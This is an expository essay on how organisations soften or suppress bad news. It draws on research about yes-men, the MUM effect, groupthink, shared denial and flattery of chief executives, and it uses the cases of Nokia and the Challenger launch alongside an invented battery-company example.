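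Hanson offers two explanations for why bosses reveal their views. They may want to display dominance, or they may have bosses of their own, who think less of a manager whose subordinates disagree with him. Such a manager gains from telling his staff what he thinks, so that they can agree with him. Even a chief executive has investors, customers and suppliers to impress. Hanson gives no data for either explanation, and a boss may have more innocent reasons to reveal his views. The battery company's staff, for example, could hardly prepare a launch without knowing the date. The objection still shows that the model is better at explaining why employees shade their reports than how they learn what to say.

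### Evidence from experiments

Direct tests are scarce. More than twenty years after Prendergast's paper, Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval (2014), in *Ingratiation*, knew of no earlier empirical study in economics of employees who adopt a superior's opinions to please him, or of superiors who reward them for it. Their working paper, *Ingratiation and Favoritism* (2012), details the experiment they ran to fill this gap. In Lyon, France, 500 students rated a painting, a piece of reggae, a carbon tax and a proposal to regularise illegal immigrants. In each round, three "workers" answered quiz questions. They also learned their "manager's" opinion on one topic and could change their own. The manager, who was on a fixed wage, could then look up their scores and opinions, and gave one worker 10 points and the others 5.

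When a manager chose which worker got 10 points, workers whose opinions had differed from the manager's moved towards his in 57 per cent of cases. Some people may do this because they like to fit in or are unsure of their taste. When a random draw decided who got the points, so that agreement earned nothing, the figure was 32 per cent, and exact matches fell from 11 per cent to 5 per cent. Most managers chose the best performer, but workers with closer opinions were also more likely to win. Managers gave agreement less weight when they knew that workers could fake it.

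This study does not test Prendergast's model directly. In the model, a manager rewards agreement because it is his only evidence of effort. The managers in the study could see the quiz scores, and a worker's taste in reggae is not evidence of effort. They still rewarded agreement, so managers probably do so for reasons that the model leaves out. The students also had only a few euros at stake, and they never had to hide a fault in a product.

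Robin and colleagues then tried some remedies. Workers changed their opinions less often when they lost a point for doing so. When the manager's pay depended on the workers' scores, workers gained less by agreeing with the manager, but they still gained something. The working paper reported that measuring performance better gave it more weight in managers' decisions, but the published version found little effect.

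They compare their result on managers' pay with a 2009 field experiment by Bandiera and colleagues. Managers on a fixed wage favoured workers with whom they had social ties, regardless of ability. Performance pay for managers raised the productivity of able workers, especially those without such ties. In both experiments, managers' performance pay depended on how well the workers did. A bonus for launching on 1 September would also be a form of performance pay, but it would make the battery company's product executive keener to hear that testing is on track.

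## How bad news is softened on its way up

When an employee speaks up, the person who decides may still hear a weaker version of what she said. The battery engineer reported three overheating units and asked for eight more weeks, but the chief executive heard that testing was on track. Her manager and the product executive each changed the message only a little, and each could defend his wording.

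### True statements that mislead

Bad news can reach the top late even when no one conceals it. If five managers in a row each save a problem for their next fortnightly meeting, and each has just missed one, a warning from mid-June reaches the top in late August, perhaps days before a launch.

An average can hide a fault even when every number is correct. Suppose testers charge 200 batteries in a hot room and three overheat, then charge 1,800 at ordinary temperatures and none do. The manager can correctly report that 99.85 per cent of 2,000 units passed. This figure also predicts the right number of failures among customers, because they too will charge one battery in ten in a hot room. But it doesn't show that every failure happened in the heat, so it gives readers no reason to ask about the cooling plate.

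Managers can also lower a risk estimate in good faith. Suppose the engineer puts the chance of a faulty plate at 30 per cent, and each of five managers above her thinks the person below him is slightly alarmist and cuts the figure by a fifth. It falls to 24, 19, 15, 12 and finally 10 per cent. One correction might be sensible, but here five people correct for the same suspected alarmism. If the chief executive would delay the launch at 20 per cent, the second manager unknowingly prevents the delay by cutting the figure to 19.

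Often the number disappears. The engineer's estimate of a 30 per cent chance of a faulty plate becomes "a possible cooling issue", and then an entry in a list of risks, with the name of the person responsible and a review date. The entry sounds less serious than the estimate because someone is managing the risk, even if that only means the engineer will repeat the same test.

### The arithmetic of five layers

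Suppose each manager passes a warning on intact 80 per cent of the time and weakens it otherwise. The chance that it gets through five layers of management intact is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Removing two layers would raise this to 51 per cent, and persuading all five managers to pass warnings on intact 90 per cent of the time would raise it to 59 per cent.

The multiplication assumes that managers soften warnings independently of one another, which is doubtful when they share a motive. Suppose that in half of the company's projects nobody has a reason to soften anything, and every warning gets through intact. In the other half, all five managers have a bonus that depends on the launch date, and each passes on only 60 per cent of warnings intact. The average is still 80 per cent. Across all projects, 54 per cent of warnings now arrive at full strength, more than before, but in the projects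 with the bonus only 8 per cent do.

A chief executive who hears promptly about problems in routine projects may trust his reporting system too much. If one in five projects tied to bonuses has a serious fault that somebody has reported, and he hears no unsoftened warning about a particular one, he should lower his estimate of the chance that it has such a fault only from 20 per cent to about 19.

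### Reluctance when nothing is at stake

People soften bad news even when no bonus is at stake. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named the reluctance to pass on bad news the MUM effect, for keeping mum about undesirable messages. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Rosen and Tesser designed their 1970 experiment to rule out other reasons for holding back, such as the recipient's earlier behaviour towards the messenger, a working relationship between them, or an obvious reward or punishment. Dibble's *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* (2008) calls the effect a robust finding.

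People can be reluctant to pass on bad news even when they will never meet the recipient. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* describes an experiment in which researchers left postcards, as if lost, on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. In every city except Madrid, more cards were returned when the news was good for the recipient than when it was bad, but only if the message was important. The strangers who found the cards had no career reason to withhold bad news. If managers behave similarly, they will be most reluctant to pass on bad news when it is important.

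Researchers disagree about why people are reluctant to give bad news. In *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013), 330 women took part in pairs, and one of each pair gave the other good or bad news. Messengers were reluctant to give bad news to both friends and strangers, and the results fitted best with the idea that they worried about how they would look. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* reports an experiment with 309 people that suggests a different reason, a private fear of distressing the recipient. It made no difference whether the recipient had contacted them face to face, by text message or by email.

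The best remedy depends on why managers soften bad news. Anonymous reports might help a manager who worries about his image, but one who wants to spare his boss distress would need to see the boss take bad news calmly. Neither experiment tested this on managers, and both used a single messenger with little to lose, so they cannot show how much a warning weakens over several layers of management. They do suggest that some softening would remain in a company that never punished anyone.

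### Why firms discourage messages that bypass managers

An engineer's warning would stay intact if she sent it straight to the chief executive. Many firms discourage this and expect employees to follow the chain of command by going through their immediate superior. One explanation is that top managers have too little time to hear from everyone. Another, from Friebel and Raith's *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication* (2001), is that an open channel to the top can give managers a reason to hire weak subordinates.

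In one model, a company hires a manager without knowing whether he is good at the job. He recruits and trains a subordinate, and chooses how much effort to put into getting a good one. The company then sees whether his unit succeeds. If he is bad at his job and she is good at hers, she can prove it, but the probability that her proof reaches the top depends on how open the channel is. If the proof arrives, the company dismisses him and promotes her. Otherwise it keeps him after a success and replaces him after a failure.

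Suppose a bad manager's unit succeeds 40 per cent of the time with a good subordinate and 20 per cent with a bad one. His chance of keeping his job then depends on the channel.

| Channel to the top | With a good subordinate | With a bad subordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 40% | 20% |
| Open enough for 75% of proofs to arrive | 10% | 20% |

When subordinates cannot send proof to his superiors, a manager wants the best subordinate he can find. When they can, a good subordinate halves his chance of keeping his job, because he keeps it only if the unit succeeds and her proof fails to arrive. A good subordinate and a weak one are equally safe for him when half of all proofs arrive.

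A fully open channel therefore brings in no proof if the company has no control over hiring, because bad managers choose bad subordinates, who have nothing to prove. A closed channel brings in no proof either, but it leaves bad managers with a reason to hire well. Friebel and Raith show that closing the channel is then more profitable than opening it fully, unless the company places a high value on future output or gains something else from openness. Under other conditions, the best policy may be a partly or fully open channel.

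In this model, the subordinate's message is that she is better than her boss, not that a product is dangerous. A warning about an overheating battery would count as one of the other gains from openness, and the larger those gains, the more open the channel should be. In practice, the two messages can be hard to separate. If the engineer's manager approved the cooling plate, her test results are also evidence against him, so he has his own reason to hold them back. A rule that protects him from a rival will then also block the warning, which is a reason to give safety concerns a separate route, such as a hotline.

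Friebel and Raith also consider paying severance to a manager who loses his job although his unit did well. If the payment covers his whole loss, a good subordinate no longer threatens him, and the firm can keep letting subordinates communicate directly with top management. As indirect evidence that firms worry about this problem, they cite a survey of 305 firms in which only 9 per cent had subordinates appraise their managers. But firms may avoid such appraisals for other reasons, including doubts about their accuracy.

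### Nokia and the smartphone

At the end of 2007, the Finnish company Nokia sold half of all smartphones worldwide. By 2010 its share had fallen to about a third, and in 2013 Microsoft acquired its phone business. In *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, Vuori and Huy (2016) used 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts to trace part of the decline to what managers told one another.

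Nokia's top managers feared competitors and investors. They knew about the iPhone roughly a year before its launch, and the chief executive raised Nokia's lack of a touch screen at every meeting of his executive group. One top manager said his hair stood on end when he learned that Apple had based the phone's operating system on its computer operating system. They also feared that weak quarterly results would cost them their jobs. Another top manager said he could not admit in public that Symbian, Nokia's main smartphone operating system, needed replacing, because sales would suffer.

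Middle managers feared their superiors and one another. Many had seen the chairman, who had been chief executive until 2006, shout at people in front of their colleagues, or had heard about it. Reorganisations had forced some to reapply for their jobs. Managers competing for resources feared that their project would be cancelled if they gave an honest schedule. Those who doubted another unit's account expected that unit to retaliate if they said so. Few middle managers feared Apple, and several thought the iPhone was a bad phone because it lacked 3G, the faster mobile connection of the time.

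Top and middle managers' fears reinforced each other. Top managers feared Apple, so they demanded touch-screen phones quickly. Middle managers were afraid to refuse and promised dates they privately doubted. Top managers took these promises as evidence that their demands were feasible and kept pressing for new models. The software teams patched Symbian for each model instead of rebuilding it, so quality declined, competitors pulled ahead, and the pressure grew. Top managers also softened bad news on its way down, playing down the threat from Apple and Google to keep up confidence and sales. As a result, middle managers saw less need for a difficult argument with their superiors.

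At Nokia, some of the softening took the form of understated delays. One software unit expected to miss a deadline but kept quiet because it thought another unit would slip first, giving it six extra weeks without blame. A top manager recalled that phones came out one or two years late, but people always described them as one or two months from ready. No one starts a six-month repair on a product due in two months, so these repeated small understatements ruled out the larger repairs that Nokia needed.

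Other managers did more than soften bad news. One middle manager remembered a supervisor telling staff to move the data points on a chart to give a better impression, and said that people lied directly to top management. The deception worked partly because the top team included no software engineers. Vuori and Huy contrast this with Apple, where Steve Jobs also frightened his managers but knew the technology too well for them to mislead him about it. If they are right, fear among employees does the most damage when leaders cannot check what they are told.

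Some warnings at Nokia did reach top managers, who did not act on them. A leader in the team building MeeGo, the planned replacement for Symbian, said that he and others had warned of a delay of at least six months and that top managers told them to work faster. A software vice president who said that a plan was unworkable lost some of his responsibilities, while someone else promised to deliver it. One top manager admitted that he and his colleagues believed the optimists partly because they found the alternative, buying software from another company, horrible to contemplate. Vuori and Huy (2022), in *Regulating Top Managers’ Emotions During Strategy Making*, found that other groups in the company later helped top managers contain such reactions, as Nokia moved from phones to network equipment.

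Vuori and Huy asked some of the middle managers they interviewed whether they had hidden problems out of calculated self-interest. One said he knew it would be better to talk early, because a delay would hurt him more later, but he could not make himself do it. He compared his silence to putting off a visit to the dentist.

All of this comes from people who already knew that Nokia had lost. Both groups also look fairly good in an account where fear silenced the middle managers and false reports misled the top managers. Vuori and Huy tried to limit these problems by asking people at different levels about the same events and checking their answers against internal documents and press reports. Of 23 informants who saw their model, 21 agreed with it. They also sent a summary to 331 former managers and invited disagreement. Only 37 replied, and 34 of them confirmed the main findings.

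### Other explanations of Nokia's decline

In an article on the website Paul Writer, Vuori and Huy reject three common explanations for Nokia's decline: that its technology was inferior to Apple's, that the company was complacent, and that its leaders did not see the iPhone coming. They have strong evidence against the third, since confidential documents from the time confirm that top managers recognised the lack of touch screens and gave it high priority. Their case against complacency holds for top managers but less well for the rest of the company. Their interviewees describe middle managers as overconfident, and keyboard phones were selling so well that some people asked why Nokia needed touch screens at all.

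Inferior technology is the hardest of the three explanations to dismiss. Developers inside and outside Nokia already found Symbian difficult to work with in 2005, and top managers knew that a replacement would take years. Competition had moved from radio technology to software, where Apple and Google were strong. Other established phone makers also lost ground between 2007 and 2010, when Motorola's share of all mobile phones fell from 14 to 2 per cent and Sony Ericsson's from 9 to 3. Samsung prospered after it adopted Google's Android, while Nokia chose to keep developing its own software in the hope of lasting profits. Top managers could have made that strategic decision even with perfect reports.

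Nokia's structure also played a part. The company ran 40 to 50 product programmes a year, and the team behind each one wanted its own changes to Symbian, which left little time to improve the underlying system. Cai and Canales (2023) read the case as evidence about both the company's structure and how its top team interpreted competition.

Vuori and Huy do not claim that fear was the only cause, and a study of one company cannot measure how much it contributed. Accurate reports might have led top managers to see sooner that Symbian was beyond repair, and to consider outside software before February 2011, when a new chief executive formed an alliance with Microsoft, but such reports would not have given Nokia a better operating system in 2008. As it was, one top manager described the failure of the N97, which Nokia hoped would beat the iPhone in 2009, as sudden and unexpected.

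## Groupthink in executive teams

Fear and pay can explain why subordinates withhold their views, but an executive team can also make a bad decision that all its members sincerely support. The best-known explanation is groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for what happens when a cohesive group's drive for agreement overrides its appraisal of alternatives. Managers and journalists use the word freely, but researchers have found support for only parts of the theory.

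### Janis's model

Janis introduced the idea of groupthink in 1971 and drew it from American foreign policy. He compared disasters, such as the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam War, with two decisions he thought sound, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, set out his model as a chain in which certain conditions make a group seek agreement, this tendency produces symptoms, the symptoms lead to faults in decision-making, and the faults make success unlikely.

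Janis considered cohesion necessary but not sufficient for groupthink. A cohesive group is more at risk if it is insulated from outsiders, its leader is not impartial, it lacks methodical procedures, and its members share a background and outlook. Stress adds to the risk, whether it comes from an outside threat, when members see little hope of a better solution than the leader's, or from a temporary loss of confidence after a recent failure. The battery company's top team would meet most of these conditions if its members were close, met without the test engineers, heard the chief executive open each meeting by defending the launch date, and feared running out of cash.

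Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable, explain away warnings together, take their own morality for granted and hold stereotyped views of opponents. They put pressure on dissenters, censor their own doubts and believe that everyone agrees. Some become what he called mindguards, who shield the group from unwelcome information. At the battery company, the product executive would be a mindguard if he kept the hot-room results off the agenda to spare his colleagues a distraction.

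A group in this state considers too few objectives and alternatives. It does not re-examine its preferred plan or the ones it has rejected. It searches poorly for information, favours facts that suit it, and makes no contingency plans. The battery company's executives might never discuss launching with a software limit on charging, and might have no plan for a recall.

Janis wrote in 1989 that an investigator should diagnose groupthink only after finding practically all of its symptoms, along with the conditions that lead to it and the decision-making faults that result from it. Most everyday uses of the word don't meet this standard.

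### Cohesion and the directive leader

Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies of a theory that had entered textbooks and dictionaries within a few years. The studies give little support to the idea that cohesion, which Janis thought the most important condition, leads to groupthink. Experimenters created cohesion by putting friends together, telling strangers they were compatible, or offering the best group a reward. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed 11 laboratory studies and found that these manipulations had little or no effect. In several studies, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less, perhaps because objecting among friends is less risky. Esser also cites a meta-analysis of nine experiments that found no overall link between cohesion and the quality of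 decisions, although large groups whose cohesion comes from personal liking may make worse decisions.

Janis's historical cases do not establish whether cohesion leads to groupthink. The psychologist Clark McCauley re-examined eight of them and judged that all eight groups were cohesive but only six had suffered from groupthink. Defenders of the theory can argue that a few minutes of encouragement in a laboratory do not create the loyalty of a president's inner circle. If they are right, the claim about cohesion remains untested.

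The evidence about directive leaders, who promote their own solution, is better. In 1985 Carrie Leana asked teams of college students to decide the order in which a company should lay off six employees. Some teams had worked together before and others had not. Some leaders stated their preferred solution early, while others encouraged participation. Teams with directive leaders proposed and discussed fewer solutions and tended to accept the leader's, though their members privately agreed with it less. These students behaved like yes-men, and a leader who looked only at the team's decision would have overestimated his support. Contrary to Janis's theory, members of teams that had not worked together held back more facts, which was the only clear effect of cohesion.

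Other experiments support the same conclusion about leadership. Richardson Ahlfinger and Esser (2001), in *Testing the groupthink model*, found that groups whose leaders promoted a solution discussed fewer facts, decided faster and showed more symptoms of groupthink. Choosing members who were prone to conform did not have these effects. Outside the laboratory, Schafer and Crichlow (1996), in *Antecedents of groupthink*, linked faulty decision-making to a lack of impartial leadership and methodical procedures, but not to similarity among members or a recent failure.

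Aldag and Fuller object that part of the leadership result is true almost by definition, because a group whose leader allows no open discussion of alternatives will discuss few of them. The objection has less force against Leana's finding about private agreement, which her set-up did not guarantee. How much harm directive leaders do also remains uncertain. Turner and Pratkanis note that the leadership experiments did not find that directive leaders produced worse decisions, but one experiment did not measure decision quality and Leana's task had no objectively correct answer.

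### Do the symptoms belong together?

The theory of groupthink claims that a set of symptoms occurs together and has a common cause, so a domineering leader alone is not enough to show groupthink. Aldag and Fuller found no study whose results all agreed with the model, and no rigorous evidence that the symptoms occur together. Questionnaires have not provided that evidence either. Esser reports that one questionnaire had five questions for each symptom, but answers about the same symptom barely agreed, with reliability scores between 0.02 and 0.46, where 1 is perfect. His statistical analysis of the answers found three underlying factors instead of one for each of the eight symptoms.

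In 2000 the management researcher Won-Woo Park tested 23 predictions from Janis's groupthink model in a role-playing experiment. Two held, and seven came out significantly in the opposite direction, according to Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*. Park concluded that Janis was partly correct, but that seems too favorable given these results.

Case studies seem to support groupthink theory more, but researchers usually choose disasters and then search them for symptoms. Aldag and Fuller cite evidence that people who know a decision ended badly infer that the group's decision-making was poor. Researchers can also disagree about the same event. One study classed the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran as groupthink, but a more systematic comparison of ten cases did not.

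### One ally

Groups can reach false agreement without all the causes Janis described. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several others, who were secretly working with him, had given the same wrong answer. Many participants repeated the wrong answer at least some of the time, even though the right one was obvious. They did so much less often when one other person in the room answered correctly.

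An ally matters even more when people misjudge how many others agree with them. Aldag recalls the older idea of pluralistic ignorance, in which each person who dislikes a plan thinks he is alone and so says nothing. Suppose three of the battery company's six executives doubt the launch date, but each will speak only if someone else does first. Everyone appears to agree when the meeting ends, though all three would have spoken if the finance chief had voiced a doubt. Asch's participants were not judging their boss's plan, so an ally may help less when the chief executive has already announced his choice.

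### Facts that only one person knows

Even an honest and fearless group can decide badly if its members do not share what they know. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus reported in 1985 that groups tended to discuss facts every member already knew, and could miss the option their combined knowledge favoured.

Suppose five executives all know the same three reasons to launch a battery on time: retailers expect it, the company needs the cash, and a rival is close behind. Each executive also knows one reason to delay that the others don't, and all eight reasons carry equal weight. The head of operations, for example, knows that the battery has failed in a hot room, and the head of purchasing knows that the supplier has changed the alloy in the cooling plate. Each executive arrives with three reasons to launch and one to delay, so all five honestly favour the launch. If they pooled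 their facts, they would have five reasons to delay and three to launch.

Discussion may not reveal enough of the case against a risky decision to change executives' minds. Suppose five executives all know the same three reasons to launch, and each also knows a different reason to delay. If each has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any reason he knows, the probability that someone mentions a given shared reason is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for a reason only one of them knows. After the meeting, each executive still knows three reasons to launch but, on average, only 2.2 reasons to delay, his own and 1.2 of the other four. If the chance of mentioning a reason were 60 per cent, he would know an average of 3.4 reasons to delay, enough to change his mind.

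In some groupthink experiments, researchers gave each member facts that the others lacked, then counted how many of those facts the group shared. In two of those that Esser reviewed, groups shared fewer facts when their leader was directive or had a strong need for power. A chief executive who announces his view early can therefore miss information, even if every executive in the room is loyal and unafraid. Reassuring them that they may disagree would not be enough, because they don't yet know that they have a reason to.

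### When denial spreads

All the executives may also see the same bad news and explain it away. In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou offers a theory of how this spreads. He assumes that people care about how a project turns out and also feel hope or dread while they wait. When bad news arrives, each person can face it or explain it away. Explaining it away preserves hope but leads them to continue a project they should drop.

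An invented example shows how one person's choice depends on the others'. Five executives each decide whether to keep pushing for the launch, which takes 1 point of effort. They are at first 80 per cent sure that the cooling plate is sound. Each executive who pushes adds 2 points to everyone's final result, including his own, if the plate is sound, and subtracts 2 if it is faulty. While they wait for the result, they also feel hope or dread worth a quarter of the points they expect. An executive who always explains bad news away knows he does this, so he never becomes more than 80 per cent sure that the plate is sound.

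A test then shows that the plate is faulty. The table gives the total for one executive.

| The other four | He faces the news | He explains it away |
|---|---|---|
| Stop pushing | 0 | −1 effort, −2 final loss, +1.9 hope = −1.1 |
| Keep pushing | −8 final loss, −2 dread = −10 | −1 effort, −10 final loss, +1.5 hope = −9.5 |

He is better off facing the news if his colleagues stop, but if they carry on, the damage they do makes the truth more frightening, and he is better off explaining it away. The same five people with the same test result can settle into realism, where nobody loses anything, or denial, where each loses 9.5 points. Bénabou calls this the Mutually Assured Delusion principle. It does not depend on fear of punishment, and nobody learns anything from his colleagues' behaviour, because they have all seen the same test result.

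In general, both outcomes are possible for some strength of hope and dread if

(1 − q)(H − L) < (1 − α)(−L)

where q is the group's initial confidence, H and L are the results in the good and bad cases when everyone pushes on, and 1 − α is the share of each person's result that depends on the others. In the example, the left side is 0.2 × 20 = 4 and the right side is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Both outcomes then occur if people feel between 21 and 30 per cent of the expected result in advance.

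Denial spreads in this model only when other people's mistakes do harm. If their extra effort helps even after bad news, as in a losing sports team, their optimism makes the news less bad and so easier to face. Bénabou calls this group morale, and it can leave everyone better off.

Bénabou also defines cohesion differently. In his model, a group is more cohesive the more each member's fate depends on the others and the harder it is to leave, and the members need not like one another. This may be one reason why experiments that manipulated friendship found so little, although those experiments did not test his version either.

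In a hierarchy, subordinates depend more on leaders than leaders depend on them. If a chief executive launches a faulty battery, the engineer's manager can lose his job, but the manager's own overoptimism does the chief executive little harm. The chief executive's beliefs therefore strongly influence the manager's, while the manager's have little effect on the chief executive's. If the chief executive accepts the test result and delays the launch, the manager can accept it too, because it no longer threatens him. If the chief executive presses on, the manager has a strong reason to persuade himself that the plate is sound. Prendergast's yes-man slants his report but keeps his own opinion, whereas this manager comes to believe what he says. A confidential hotline would not help him much, because he has no doubts to report.

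Bénabou cites experiments in which people who learned how they ranked on an intelligence test adjusted their beliefs less after bad news than after good. He also cites a study of the American housing bubble, which found that mid-level managers who worked in mortgage securitization were more likely than property lawyers, or analysts who covered other industries, to buy a house at the peak. The managers were risking their own money, so they were probably not just repeating what their bosses wanted to hear. Both findings suggest that people deceive themselves when they have a stake in the outcome, but neither shows that denial spreads from one colleague to another or down from a leader.

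### The Challenger teleconference

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Writers on groupthink have used the case ever since. Hot gas had escaped past rubber seals, called O-rings, in a booster rocket made by Morton Thiokol. The evening before the launch, 34 people in three locations had discussed the cold weather by telephone, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*.

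According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol's plant in Utah, heard the forecast on the afternoon of 27 January and called a meeting of engineers. He recalled that they were "very adamant" about their concerns because the temperature would be far below any for which they had data. Allan McDonald, the company's representative at the launch site, asked that its vice-president of engineering take part because he wanted an engineering decision, not a programme management one. That evening the engineer Roger Boisjoly presented the evidence on the seals. The forecast for the planned launch time was about 26°F, and Thiokol advised in writing against launching below 53°F.

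Four of the engineers later testified that NASA's rocket specialists had attacked the data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. NASA officials said they had not accepted the advice because the data "didn't hold together". Thiokol's staff then conferred privately, and its managers withdrew the objection, although its engineers still opposed the launch.

Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer searched the Commission's report for statements that bore on Janis's model. Of the 88 they scored, twice as many indicated groupthink as indicated its absence. The proportion indicating groupthink rose during the 24 hours before the launch and then stayed high. Aldag and Fuller reply that the study did not compare the launch with a sound decision, found no statements about cohesion, and may have mistaken the ordinary process of settling on a decision for a symptom of groupthink.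 Of two other analyses that relied mainly on the same report, one found all eight symptoms, while the other found no illusion of invulnerability, belief in the group's morality or stereotyping of outsiders.

The teleconference also fits Janis's theory poorly, because the engineers voiced their doubts. They worked for a different organisation from the NASA managers and argued with them for much of the evening. Some people did hold back. Ebeling did not confront his managers that night and said ten years later that he should have done more, according to the Online Ethics Center. Janis's account of directive leaders, the part of his theory with the best experimental support, fits better. Boisjoly described Thiokol's general manager, Jerry Mason, as pressing for the launch, and NASA, the company's customer, had already made its displeasure clear. But a manager can give in to a superior or a customer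 without belonging to a cohesive group or sharing its illusions.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan looked for the cause in the years before the call. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" for how people gradually come to treat a departure from a standard as normal. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study of the ‘Normalization of Deviance’* (Hond, 2025) describes how this happened with the O-rings. Engineers found damage, worked out a cause and made a repair. The shuttle kept returning, so the repairs seemed to work, and NASA came to see the damage as an acceptable risk. By January 1986 the engineers needed data to show that flying was unsafe, and they did not have enough.

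Past safe flights are weaker evidence of safety than they feel. The space shuttle programme had completed 24 flights safely before Challenger's last launch. Even if every launch had carried a 4 per cent risk of disaster, the chance of that record would have been 0.96²⁴, or about 38 per cent. The earlier flights in warmer weather also provided little evidence about the risk of a launch near 26°F.

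As The Field Guide summarises Vaughan's account, NASA's managers broke no rules, and their mistake came from following the organisation's norms. She rejected the idea that they had knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. If she is right, a devil's advocate on the call would have faced the same demand for proof as the engineers did. Her explanation fits the long record of tolerated damage better than groupthink does, since no single group or meeting produced that record.

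Groupthink does not fully explain why NASA's senior officials did not hear the warnings about Challenger. In July 1985, after an earlier flight had damaged a seal, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall centre, waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger. The two most senior officials in the launch decision, Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, did not know about the constraint or the waivers. They were also not told about the objections that engineers raised on the eve of the launch. Mulloy's colleague Judson Lovingood had suggested alerting Aldrich, but Stanley Reinartz, who managed Marshall's shuttle projects, told the Commission that he had decided against it. Marshall's director, William Lucas, said that the reporting chain did not require him to pass the concerns on.

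The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. It reached that judgement after the disaster, and Moore and Aldrich might have found the data as unconvincing as Marshall's managers did. But nobody gave the senior officials the warning, so a drive for agreement among them cannot explain why they did not act on it.

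## How power and flattery affect chief executives and boards

A chief executive can hear a warning in full and still give it too little weight. Power may make this more likely, because people flatter someone who can help their careers and claim to agree with him more than they do. Their praise makes him more confident in his own judgement, and confident leaders take less advice. He may also fill his team with people who share his beliefs, and the directors who could overrule him may each assume that the others are satisfied.

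### Why power attracts agreement

In Prendergast's theory, a worker agrees with her superior because the firm treats agreement as a sign of effort. She may also agree simply to make him like her. Rusinowska and Vergopoulos (2016), in *Ingratiation and Favoritism in Organizations*, model a manager who favours people who share his views. He states his opinion on some question as a number between 0 and 1. The worker then states hers, which may differ from what she really thinks. The closer her answer is to his, the more he tends to inflate his report on her work. The firm has its own rough measure of her work and cuts his pay when his report strays from it. In the model, the opinion she states is

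(k × his opinion + (1 + c) × her real opinion) ÷ (k + 1 + c), where k = t² ÷ λ

Here t is the effect of his report on her pay, λ is the firm's penalty for a report that strays, and c is how burdensome she finds her effort.

Suppose the battery engineer would rate the cooling plate's soundness at 0.2 and her manager rates it at 0.8. With t = 1, λ = 0.5 and c = 1, she says 0.5. If his report matters twice as much for her pay and her effort stays the same, she says 0.68, because he inflates the report more and each point of inflation earns her more. If the firm instead quadruples the penalty, she says 0.32.

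The penalty works only if someone above the manager can check his reports. A chief executive has only the board above him, and directors rarely see his executives at work.

A chief executive can also offer rewards outside his own company, such as a recommendation for a seat on another board. In *Set up for a Fall*, Park, Westphal and Stern (2011) tested whether prominent chief executives attract more flattery. In January 2001 they sent surveys to the heads of 1,350 American public companies with sales above $100 million, and the final sample was 451 of these chief executives. They also surveyed people who had a chance to flatter the chief executives, both outside directors on the same boards and executives they had talked to in the past year, and 3,135 replied.

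Over twelve months, the average respondent slightly exaggerated his praise of the chief executive's insight on strategy 3.6 times, and 3.3 times he expressed more agreement than he felt. Chief executives with more board seats, more prestigious degrees and exclusive club memberships received more of this flattery, especially from people of lower standing.

### How praise affects strategy

People easily recognise flattery directed at others but are less suspicious when they receive it themselves, according to research cited by Park and colleagues. Skilled flatterers may present a compliment as a request for advice. Others say something partly true. One manager recalled praising a chief executive for leading his company through a rough patch, without mentioning that the industry had been recovering at the same time, which could have been the main reason for the turnaround.

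Repetition makes praise more convincing. Suppose a chief executive thinks he has an even chance of being an above-average strategist. If his peers would praise an above-average strategist 80 per cent of the time and anyone else 40 per cent of the time, three independent compliments should raise his estimate to 89 per cent. If they flatter almost everyone, and the true figures are 95 and 90 per cent, the same compliments should raise it to only 54 per cent. He can't easily tell which figures apply, because he seldom hears the praise that others receive.

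Park and colleagues measured overconfidence by comparing each chief executive's rating of his own strategic judgement and leadership with the ratings others gave him confidentially. Chief executives who received more flattery were more overconfident. When their companies had done worse than competitors, overconfident chief executives changed strategy less over the next two years. The researchers measured strategic change by shifts in debt, the range of markets a company served, and spending, including on advertising, research and plant.

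Companies that changed less went on to perform worse, and poor performance made the chief executive's dismissal more likely. At a struggling company, a one-standard-deviation increase in flattery ultimately raised the chief executive's estimated chance of dismissal by 64 per cent, which would turn a 10 per cent chance into about 16 per cent.

The 64 per cent figure comes from a supplementary model that chains several links together, so an error in any of them would change it. The individual links are weaker than the figure suggests. The correlation between flattery and overconfidence was 0.24, so each statistically accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in the other.

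Flattery may not have caused the overconfidence, because a chief executive who plainly enjoys praise may receive more of it and might have been stubborn anyway. Park and colleagues tried to rule this out by accounting for earlier overconfidence among 313 chief executives with two years of data and, in a separate analysis, for narcissism. The results held. Flattered chief executives also had about the same reputation among their peers as others, so people were not just flattering the weakest strategists.

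Flattered chief executives heard bad news about performance, competitors and the progress of their strategy as often as other chief executives did, so not being told about problems does not seem to explain why they persist with bad strategies. They may instead have interpreted the news differently. An overconfident leader can blame poor results on the economy or on managers who carried out his plan badly, and see no reason to change the plan itself. But flattered chief executives may still have heard softer versions of the bad news, because counting how often they heard it does not show how strongly people worded it.

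Most of the people who could flatter these chief executives worked outside their companies. The results were similar with or without the chief executives' own subordinates. Even if the battery company's chief executive persuaded his team to be blunt with him, he would still hear a lot of praise from directors and executives elsewhere.

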